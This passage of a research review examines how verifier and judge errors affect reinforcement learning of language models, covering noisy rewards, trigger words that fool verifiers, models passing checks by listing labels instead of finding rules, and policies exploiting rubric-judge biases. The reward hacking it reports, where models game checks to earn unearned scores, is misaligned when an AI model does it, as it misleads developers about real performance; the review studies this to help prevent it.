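Training on closed problems from the same collection that FrontierSmith rewrites helped much less. But those problems also used a pass-or-fail reward, which required a solution to pass every test, so the comparison changes both the kind of problem and the kind of reward. A model as weak as the 9B one may fail every attempt at a hard contest problem, and under GRPO it then learns nothing from that group of attempts. Partial credit alone could therefore account for some of FrontierSmith's lead. For the larger model, the lead on ALE-Bench nearly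 disappears if only the best of five attempts counts (938 against 923).

The 9B model improved only slightly when trained on the FrontierCS problems with random rewards between 0 and 100, so exposure to the format of the problems cannot explain most of FrontierSmith's gain.

Without the filters, the 9B model scored 2.05 points lower on FrontierCS and 69 lower on ALE-Bench, keeping about three-quarters of its improvement on each. This experiment removed both the GPT-5.4 screening and the divergence filter, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from divergence. The 2.05-point loss is also not much larger than the 1.24 points the model gained from random rewards, which cannot teach it to solve the tasks. Some of that gain may come from reporting each model's best result from ten evaluations during training. There is much stronger evidence that rewriting the problems helps than that selecting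 them by divergence does.

He et al. also found that coding agents worked longer on FrontierSmith's tasks than on closed problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 113 turns on these tasks. Working longer is weak evidence of open-endedness, since agents worked only briefly on the FrontierCS problems, which experts had reviewed for open-endedness.

### What idea divergence can miss

He and colleagues call divergence between solutions a necessary but not sufficient sign of open-endedness. Measured divergence may not be necessary, because it depends on the model that writes the solutions. In the packing task, GPT-5 often tracked the blocks as a list of moves, the format required for the final answer, which made overlaps and free space hard to find. About 30 percent of its attempts were invalid, and the rest scored between 20 and 70. When Mang and colleagues added one line to the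 prompt telling GPT-5 to keep the rectangle as a two-dimensional array, invalid attempts fell to about 10 percent, and nearly 80 percent of attempts scored between 80 and 85.

GPT-5's solutions to the same task were very different under the two prompts. A filter based on its first attempts might have rejected a good task because the model kept making the same poor choice. In FrontierSmith, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, but the models being trained were much weaker Qwen models, so a task that drew varied solutions from Claude could still draw only one approach from Qwen.

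A sample of ten solutions will also miss most rare exploits. If 1 percent of solutions would exploit a fault in the verifier, a sample of ten will contain no exploit about 90 percent of the time. Finding an exploit does not necessarily help, because the filter has no category for cheating and would count the exploit in the task's favour unless the verifier agent noticed that the score was undeserved. If nine solutions share an honest strategy and the tenth uses an exploit, the judge's estimate rises from 0 to 0.2. If the honest solutions all score 0.3 and the exploit scores 1, the score-based estimate rises from 0 to 0.14, the average for FrontierSmith's tasks.

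The judge may mistake differences in wording or code structure for differences in strategy. Suppose all the solutions to a task use one method, but the judge calls 15 percent of the pairs different because the programs are organised differently. The estimate is then 0.15, about the average for closed problems. Errors of this size would be tolerable if they were the same for every task, but the filter keeps only the top-ranked candidates, so it favours tasks where the judge overestimates the variety of strategies. This is the regressional Goodhart effect, applied to selecting tasks rather than responses.

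A designer could have the judge compare descriptions of solutions instead of code. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a paper on research agents that get stuck on one idea, uses a template that describes a packing program's core strategy in a few sentences, separately from how it reads its input or stores the blocks. A judge that saw only the strategy would see fewer irrelevant differences, provided the description was accurate.

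Score-based divergence avoids the problem of wording, but it can be high even when programs share a strategy and differ only in performance. If six programs use the same algorithm, and three score 0.6 on every test while the other three exceed the time limit and score 0, the estimate is 0.36, well above the average for ALE-Bench. Random variation can also raise the estimate. If a program searches at random and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, two runs differ by about 0.14 on this measure. Running each program several times and averaging the scores would reduce the effect of random variation, but not the effect of exceeding the time limit.

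Different ideas can also earn similar scores. In one task from *FrontierCS 2*, agents improve a system that lets a client look up a database entry without revealing to the server which one. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, a method from disk storage. This made each lookup far smaller than in any other passing run. Another model scored slightly higher, although it reduced the lookup size much less. The researchers found the checksum idea only by reading the code.

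Even a perfect estimate describes only the solutions a model produces before training. As in the earlier calculation, one strategy can become dominant in as few as 20 updates if it scores slightly higher each time. He and colleagues do not report the divergence of their trained models' solutions. Their runs were also short. If the batch size of eight means eight problems, each of the 200 tasks came up about four times, so the policy had little opportunity to settle on one strategy per task.

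### Novelty search and quality-diversity

He and colleagues trace idea divergence to two older lines of research on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described novelty search, which ignores the objective and selects solutions that behave differently from those found before. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal in a maze. Selecting the robots that ended closest to the goal often led to dead ends. Novelty search, which selected robots that ended somewhere new, reached the goal more reliably.

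Novelty search measures the distance between behaviours, much as the score-based estimate measures the distance between lists of scores. But novelty search described the robot's behaviour by where it ended up, which gives some information about the route it took. A list of scores records only how well a program did, so it is a poor description of behaviour for this purpose.

Quality-diversity methods look for solutions that are varied and good. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. These methods usually search for varied solutions to a fixed problem, whereas FrontierSmith uses the variety of solutions to select problems. POET (2019), by Rui Wang and colleagues, is a closer precedent because it generates new learning environments together with solutions to them.

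FrontierSmith's judge-based estimate measures the diversity in quality-diversity but not the quality. In the example of six solutions, suppose the three greedy ones score 0.3, the two that improve a random answer score 0.5, and the one that splits the problem scores 0.9. The divergence is 0.73 whatever the scores are. But in a GRPO group, the last solution would get an advantage of +2.03, compared with +0.16 for the middle two and −0.78 for the greedy ones, so training would strongly favour it.

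A designer could borrow from MAP-Elites and compare the best score that each strategy achieves. If the gap is wide, one strategy may take over. The comparison needs several solutions for each strategy, though, because a poor first implementation can make a promising strategy look bad.

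## Which verifier errors do harm in training?

The harm a verifier error does in training depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger it than on how often it occurs. Gupta and Joshi draw this conclusion from the 58 studies in their survey. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the policy can trigger at will can halt its progress or destroy its ability to do the task, even if they were rare at first. Errors tied to particular prompts, such as a wrong entry in an answer key, usually reduce accuracy somewhat or have little effect.

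A verifier error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if its probability depends on something else about the prompt or response, such as a keyword. Nearly all the evidence comes from pass-or-fail rewards, and the results below concern those rewards unless otherwise noted.

### Random errors and the index J

A verifier with random errors still gives right responses a higher average reward than wrong ones, provided it does better than chance. If FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, a right response earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

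$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. With a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, right responses pass 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 30 percent, so *J* is 0.6. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one that ignores the response has a *J* of 0. A negative *J* means wrong responses pass more often than right ones.

When half the responses in a large GRPO group are right, this verifier passes 60 percent of the whole group, and the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.49. Right responses then get an average advantage of +0.61 and wrong ones −0.61, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect verifier. The updates still point the right way on average, but they are weaker.

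Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where such updates lead. If *p* is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, then under GRPO without a KL penalty

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. The size of *J* affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that a *J* of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as a perfect verifier. The equation also shows that a policy that never samples a right answer (*p* = 1) cannot learn one.

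They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight responses per group. The model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
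| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The model barely improved at a *J* of 0 and lost almost all its ability at −0.1, which strongly supports a turning point at zero. The claim that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged has weaker support, because every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped.

In the two settings with a *J* of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, probably because most responses were wrong at first. If 13 percent of responses are right and groups have eight responses, the expected advantage of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by about 0.75 when all the errors are false negatives, and by about 0.60 when they are all false positives. The theory predicts that false negatives do more damage late in training, when the share of wrong answers shrinks in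 proportion to 1/*t*² if there are no false negatives, but only to 1/*t* if there are some.

Noise can also lower accuracy permanently. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the reward balances the pull towards the reference policy, and a smaller *J* moves that point towards more wrong answers. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, but left out a standard limit on the size of each update.

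Some results don't fit the theory. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were flipped, although *J* was 0.4. Shao and colleagues found that purely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The update rule may strengthen habits the model already has, or the model may have seen the benchmark's problems before.

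### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, both from spring 2026, appear to contradict each other, but they studied different kinds of noise.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, so this directly tests random noise on a graded score. In their main experiment, they made a new random draw each time a prompt came up, and with some probability inverted every test result for the whole group of responses.

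Inverting a whole group's scores turns 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 into 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens 20 percent of the time, the wrong updates cancel some of the right ones, and the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one. The multiplier is again *J*, since both error rates are 0.2.

Without noise, the trained model scored 89.0 percent on the validation problems, averaged over two late evaluations. The score fell by less than 1 point at noise rates up to 20 percent, by about 2 points at 30 percent, and substantially at 40 percent. These estimates are rough because there were only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At 20 percent noise, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

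Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied answer keys that stay wrong. They used a dataset in which other researchers had replaced the correct answers to mathematics problems with answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that were meant to be wrong. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4 percent of these answers were right, which had made training on wrong answers look less harmful than it is. They removed the problems with right answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769.

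The resulting model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With one attempt per problem, it still beat the untrained model, but with several attempts it solved fewer problems. The drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answer keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

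Calculating *J* for each problem helps to explain the difference. Where the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate is 1. If it also accepts 20 percent of the wrong answers, because they match the key, *J* is −0.2, and training on that problem favours a mistake every time. If 10 percent of the problems are like this and the verifier is perfect on the rest, the average *J* is still 0.88. Plesner and colleagues' noise is different because it inverts a group's results independently in each round, so the errors average out.

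Mistakes in real datasets usually persist throughout training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original 600 examples gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected version.

Persistent errors need not do much damage, though. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks. One set of runs used weak tests, about three per task, which accept the same wrong program every time it appears. A second set used about 100 automatically generated tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But after 400 steps, the two sets of models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, and the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the loss from the weak tests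 was 0.75 points.

The share of reward going to false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. Zhang audited 2,821 of these false positives and judged that about 48 percent were actually wrong. The others mostly reflected faults in the tests, so the inflation overstates how much bad code the weak tests rewarded. Tasks could also be ranked before training by sampling 16 programs for each and counting those that passed only the weak tests. This ranking correlated at 0.80 with the false positives later rewarded.

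The two results are compatible because a wrong answer key rejects right answers, whereas a weak test suite usually accepts them along with some wrong ones. The policy can therefore keep improving under weak tests, at least with small models and short runs like Zhang's.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Some verifier errors give the policy one trick that works on every prompt, unlike a wrong answer key or a weak test suite. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such tricks into a verifier for a task that involved adding and subtracting several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could add one error at a time and still measure true accuracy. In one group of errors, the verifier accepted any response containing a chosen word, imitating judge models that a fixed phrase can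 fool.

They trained two models for 500 steps, with four responses per problem and new problems at every step. The table shows accuracy on 500 additional problems.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
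| Rejects right answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Training with a correct verifier raised Qwen3-1.7B from 20.6 to 85.6 percent, while training with the "python" trigger left it at 0.6 percent. The random errors were far more frequent at the start but did much less harm. Three runs with different random seeds gave the same pattern for the main errors, as did a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model.

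The two words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly solved the problem correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling Python code and then an invented output, instead of adding the word to a normal solution, so training reinforced a way of answering that gave wrong results.

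Egashira and colleagues measure this link with what they call conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage as if the verifier were correct, then average it over the set *S* of responses that contain the trigger:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^*$$

Suppose two of four responses are right, so the correct advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in one right response and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −⅓. A negative value means responses with the trigger tend to be worse than average.

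To test the idea, they trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word triggers, one run for each. Each trigger appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the original model's responses. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency (%) | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 0.68 |
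| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 0.72 |

When the trigger was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but did little harm, and the policy learned to answer correctly without it. A trigger and a right answer both earn a score of 1, so training reinforces whichever appears more often. The more common trigger was probably reinforced more than right answers before the policy had learned arithmetic. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rarer, because they appeared alongside correct work. Progress then stopped once nearly every response passed.

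The starting model therefore matters as much as the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that verifier error had no effect on it. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from Khalifa and colleagues, who let models overwrite the program that tested their code. Only two of eight models learned to overwrite it through reinforcement learning alone.

The verifier with the lower initial error rate can even be the worse one to train on. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one with a verifier that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at first but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it taught the policy to estimate consistently too high or too low.

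False negatives were much less dangerous, even when they were very common. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3-7B instead inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models could avoid the error and still earn a reward for correct work. They could not do this if the verifier rejected every answer to a certain kind of problem.

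### Occasional access to a correct verifier

A designer may have a reliable verifier that is too expensive to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tried using the correct verifier at regular intervals and the faulty one the rest of the time. For errors that caused a plateau, using the correct verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to restore progress, though learning was slower than with the correct verifier throughout. With the "python" trigger, using the correct verifier once every ten steps only slightly delayed the collapse, but using it once every two steps prevented the collapse.

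In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then passed every response, so all the advantages in the steps that used it were zero, and the policy learned only from the steps with the correct verifier. Final accuracy can therefore be good even though the policy still exploits the error. A developer who later returned to the faulty verifier alone would see a perfect reward whether or not accuracy was falling.

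### Models that list labels instead of finding a rule

The triggers above were artificial, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also exploit an ordinary verifier. Each task describes trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a general rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the proposed rule gives the right direction for each train in the task, so a model can pass by writing "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east" and so on, without finding a general rule.

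Their structural check renames the trains and cars and changes nothing else. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of named trains fails. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails after the renaming. They gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 of them in the hardest category.

| Model | Shortcuts, all tasks | Shortcuts, hardest tasks | Hardest tasks really solved (%) |
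|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5 nano used a shortcut on 74 percent of the hardest tasks. Some answers from GPT-5 disguised a list of specific cars as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". Eight models that had probably not had reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards took no shortcuts. OpenAI does not publish how it trained its models, so part of this comparison is guesswork. OLMo-3 32B had this training and also took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, took 13.

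A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the renaming check. With the original verifier, the reward began to diverge from the score under renaming around step 250. The gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end and was still growing. With the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero.

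The check works because the designer knew that a real rule should not depend on the trains' names. It would miss a shortcut that listed each eastbound train by its full description, such as "a red car, then a long blue car", because renaming the trains would not change their descriptions. That list would explain no more than the original list of names.

### Errors shared across prompts

Listing labels works on every task of this type, and a trigger word works on every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* tests whether it matters in itself that one exploit works on many prompts, using a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. There are only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer at every step. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the right answer and one wrong answer. The wrong answer is different for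 each prompt in some runs, while in others several prompts or all 64 share it. The false-positive rate is the same in every run.

Before training, wrong answers made up about 13 percent of the answers the verifier accepted. Training with GRPO lowered this share by 10 percentage points when each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, but raised it by 66 points when all the prompts had the same one.

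The difference arises because all the prompts use the same model weights. Training on a prompt where the verifier accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on other prompts too, and training on a prompt where the verifier rejects it makes it less likely. Training on the other prompts therefore counteracts an error limited to one prompt, but does little or nothing to counteract an error they share. When the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered whether prompts shared an error.

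This affects which errors a designer should fix first. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers on each prompt, one that was the same for every prompt and one that was specific to that prompt. Removing either kind eliminated the same number of errors, but the model reached 98.7 percent accuracy after the shared answer was removed and 90.9 percent after the specific ones were. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points. The verifier's reward was above 97 percent in every case, so a designer watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

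The paper suggests that studies of verifier errors may disagree because some errors are shared across prompts and others are not. Zhang's weak tests accepted different wrong programs on different tasks, while overwriting a test program works on every task. Nobody has measured the effect of sharing in a full-sized language model. Even in the tiny model, the results depended on the learning rate, and at the highest rates training also amplified errors limited to a single prompt.

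### What should carry over to graded scores

*J* compares how often right and wrong responses pass, so it has no direct meaning for a graded score. A similar calculation is possible, though. Suppose a response of quality *q* scores *a* + *bq* + *e*, where *e* is random noise and *b* is positive. Group normalisation removes *a* and the overall scale. In a large group, the noise multiplies the average advantage of each response by

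$$\frac{b\,\sigma_q}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

where *σ*_q and *σ*_e are the standard deviations of quality and noise. If the noise varies as much as the part of the score that reflects quality, the advantages shrink to 71 percent of their clean size. If it varies three times as much, they shrink to 32 percent. Random noise of this kind slows learning, just as it does with pass-or-fail rewards.

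Plesner and colleagues tested several patterns of random noise on their graded reward. Each pattern flipped 10 percent of the test results on average. The table shows the final share of tests passed on the validation problems.

| What each random flip inverts | Qwen3 8B (%) | GLM4 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for a group of responses | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's results for a group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
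| All results for one response | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| A single result | 85.2 | 86.4 |

All four noise patterns change a response's expected score in the same way, but noise that affected each response separately did more damage than noise that affected a whole group. Separate errors change which responses in a group look best, and normalisation then acts on the altered score differences. However, the losses were only 2 to 5 points, and most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

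The harm from systematic errors should depend on their size as well as their rate. Suppose a verifier over-credits one response in ten by 0.3. If it does so at random, every strategy gains 0.03 on average, and the ranking of strategies doesn't change. Now suppose the over-credited responses are exactly those that use one shortcut. If the shortcut should score 0.4 and honest work scores 0.6, the shortcut gets 0.7 and training favours it. If the over-credit were 0.1, the shortcut would get 0.5 and training would favour honest work. The error is dangerous when it is larger than the difference in quality between honest work and the shortcut. A pass-or-fail verifier cannot make a small error of this sort, because any wrong response it accepts gets the same score as a right one.

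Some of Egashira and colleagues' runs provide similar evidence. They made the "python" trigger work only part of the time, which lowers its average reward. When it worked 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50 percent, the policy stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a correct verifier. This is only indirect evidence about graded scores, because a reward of 1 half the time is not the same as a steady 0.5, especially after normalisation.

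The near-miss results suggest an advantage of graded scores. The verifier that accepted answers within 10 percent of the right one soon passed almost every answer, and learning stopped. A score that fell steadily with distance from the right answer would still have rewarded greater accuracy. But a graded score capped at an easy target has the same weakness, because it stops rewarding improvement once answers reach that target.

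Plesner and colleagues also replaced the real tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The reward was still the share of tests passed, but the errors now depended on the program. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy finished at 86.9 percent, close to the 88.4 percent it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 70.4 percent early in training and fell to 65.2 percent, while the verifier's scores kept rising. An exploitable error would produce this pattern, but the researchers trained only once with each verifier and did not identify a particular exploit.

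In the hedging experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, the reward model gave hedging words too much credit. This comes closer to a controlled trigger on a continuous score. The researchers varied how much of the reward model's training data favoured hedging, but did not directly vary how much extra score a hedging word earned. Holding the trigger fixed and varying its extra score would show how large that extra score has to be before a policy learns to exploit it.

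## What happens when a judge or a rubric supplies the score?

When a judge model scores responses against a rubric, training can go wrong in two ways. The judge may credit a response with something it doesn't contain, or the rubric may leave out part of what the designer wants. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge greatly reduced the first problem. Judges working without the rubric still preferred the model from before training, which showed that the second problem remained.

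### How a rubric becomes a number

As described earlier, the reward is the share of a rubric's total weight that a response earns. If *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not, that share is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

In the medical rubric imagined earlier, naming the drug is worth 5 points, the dose 3 and the warning 2. Suppose the rubric also has a weight of −2 for inventing a side effect. A response that includes the drug and the warning, omits the dose and invents no side effect earns (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75. An empty response earns 2/12, or about 0.17, for not inventing a side effect.

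One mistaken verdict can have a large effect after group normalisation. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with groups of 16. If all 16 responses should score 0.75 and the judge wrongly finds a dose in one of them, that response scores 1.0 and gets an advantage of +3.87, while the others get −0.26.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They trained on each set once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took no part in training. The panel graded the same responses against the same rubrics as the judge, so any gap between their scores comes from differences in their verdicts.

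The table compares three candidate judges with the panel's majority, using responses from the untrained model. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medical, wrongly credited | Medical, wrongly withheld | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

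The false-positive rate defined earlier counts only criteria that a response fails to meet, so it would be higher than the "wrongly credited" figures.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 percent on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical prompts and between 19 and 28 percent on science prompts. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, the share rose by a similar amount for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

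The share of new credits that are undeserved can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. If 39 new credits are undeserved and 61 are deserved, the share is 39 percent, but if the number of deserved credits later drops to 21, the share rises to 65 percent. However, the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

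Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort all 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. The most common mistake, at 36 percent, was accepting a response that met only part of a criterion, even though the grading instructions required the judge to answer yes only if the response met every part. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the response implied or left out, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

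The panel is also fallible. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored about 75. The panel may therefore have rejected some credits that were deserved.

The researchers also found a warning sign that does not require a panel. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became under the same policy when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's own score peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave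 no reason to stop earlier. The untrained model scored 0.75 on medical prompts when it was given the rubric, higher than any trained policy scored without it. Much of what the policies learned in training may therefore have been which points a rubric was likely to list.

### What the rubric leaves out

For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when judging without it. Training made the answers 2.8 times as long. On scales from 1 to 7, it raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

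The rubric weights may explain this. In a model's classification of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 percent depended on being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, which added roughly 13 points out of 100 to the total score. The share of correctness and avoidance criteria that it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. If that share had fallen to zero, the total would have dropped by only about 4 points. Listing what a good answer should mention is also easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

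This explanation rests on correlations, with one training run per setting. The 78.4 percent may also overstate the preference for the untrained model. When judging without a rubric, the judge was instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer, which favours the untrained model's shorter answers. A better judge helped with this problem too, as overall quality fell by about 1 point with the strong medical judge and 2.3 points with the weak one.

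*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each group of responses on a random subset of the rubric's criteria, redrawn at every step, to make fixed templates a less reliable way to earn reward. This cannot add criteria missing from the rubric, and if the rubric mainly rewards including certain content, most subsets will too.

### How soon a policy finds a judge's bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace what a policy has learned to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a known bias to the score. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge gives the ordinary rubric score and a second judge looks for a chosen feature. The reward is

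$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The main experiments used a bonus *α* of 0.5.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on health questions, using four biases for each task: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the favored feature had passed set thresholds. The range shows how much the starting step depends on those thresholds.

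| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of exploitation (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

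The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings in instruction following or the bonus for format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that it produced these features too rarely on those tasks to encounter the bonuses.

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means successful responses contained it less often. Within each task, the policy took longer to exploit features with lower ratios, probably because training on the clean score was discouraging them. Each task had only three exploited biases, but the pattern fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that triggers spread more easily when they accompany correct work.

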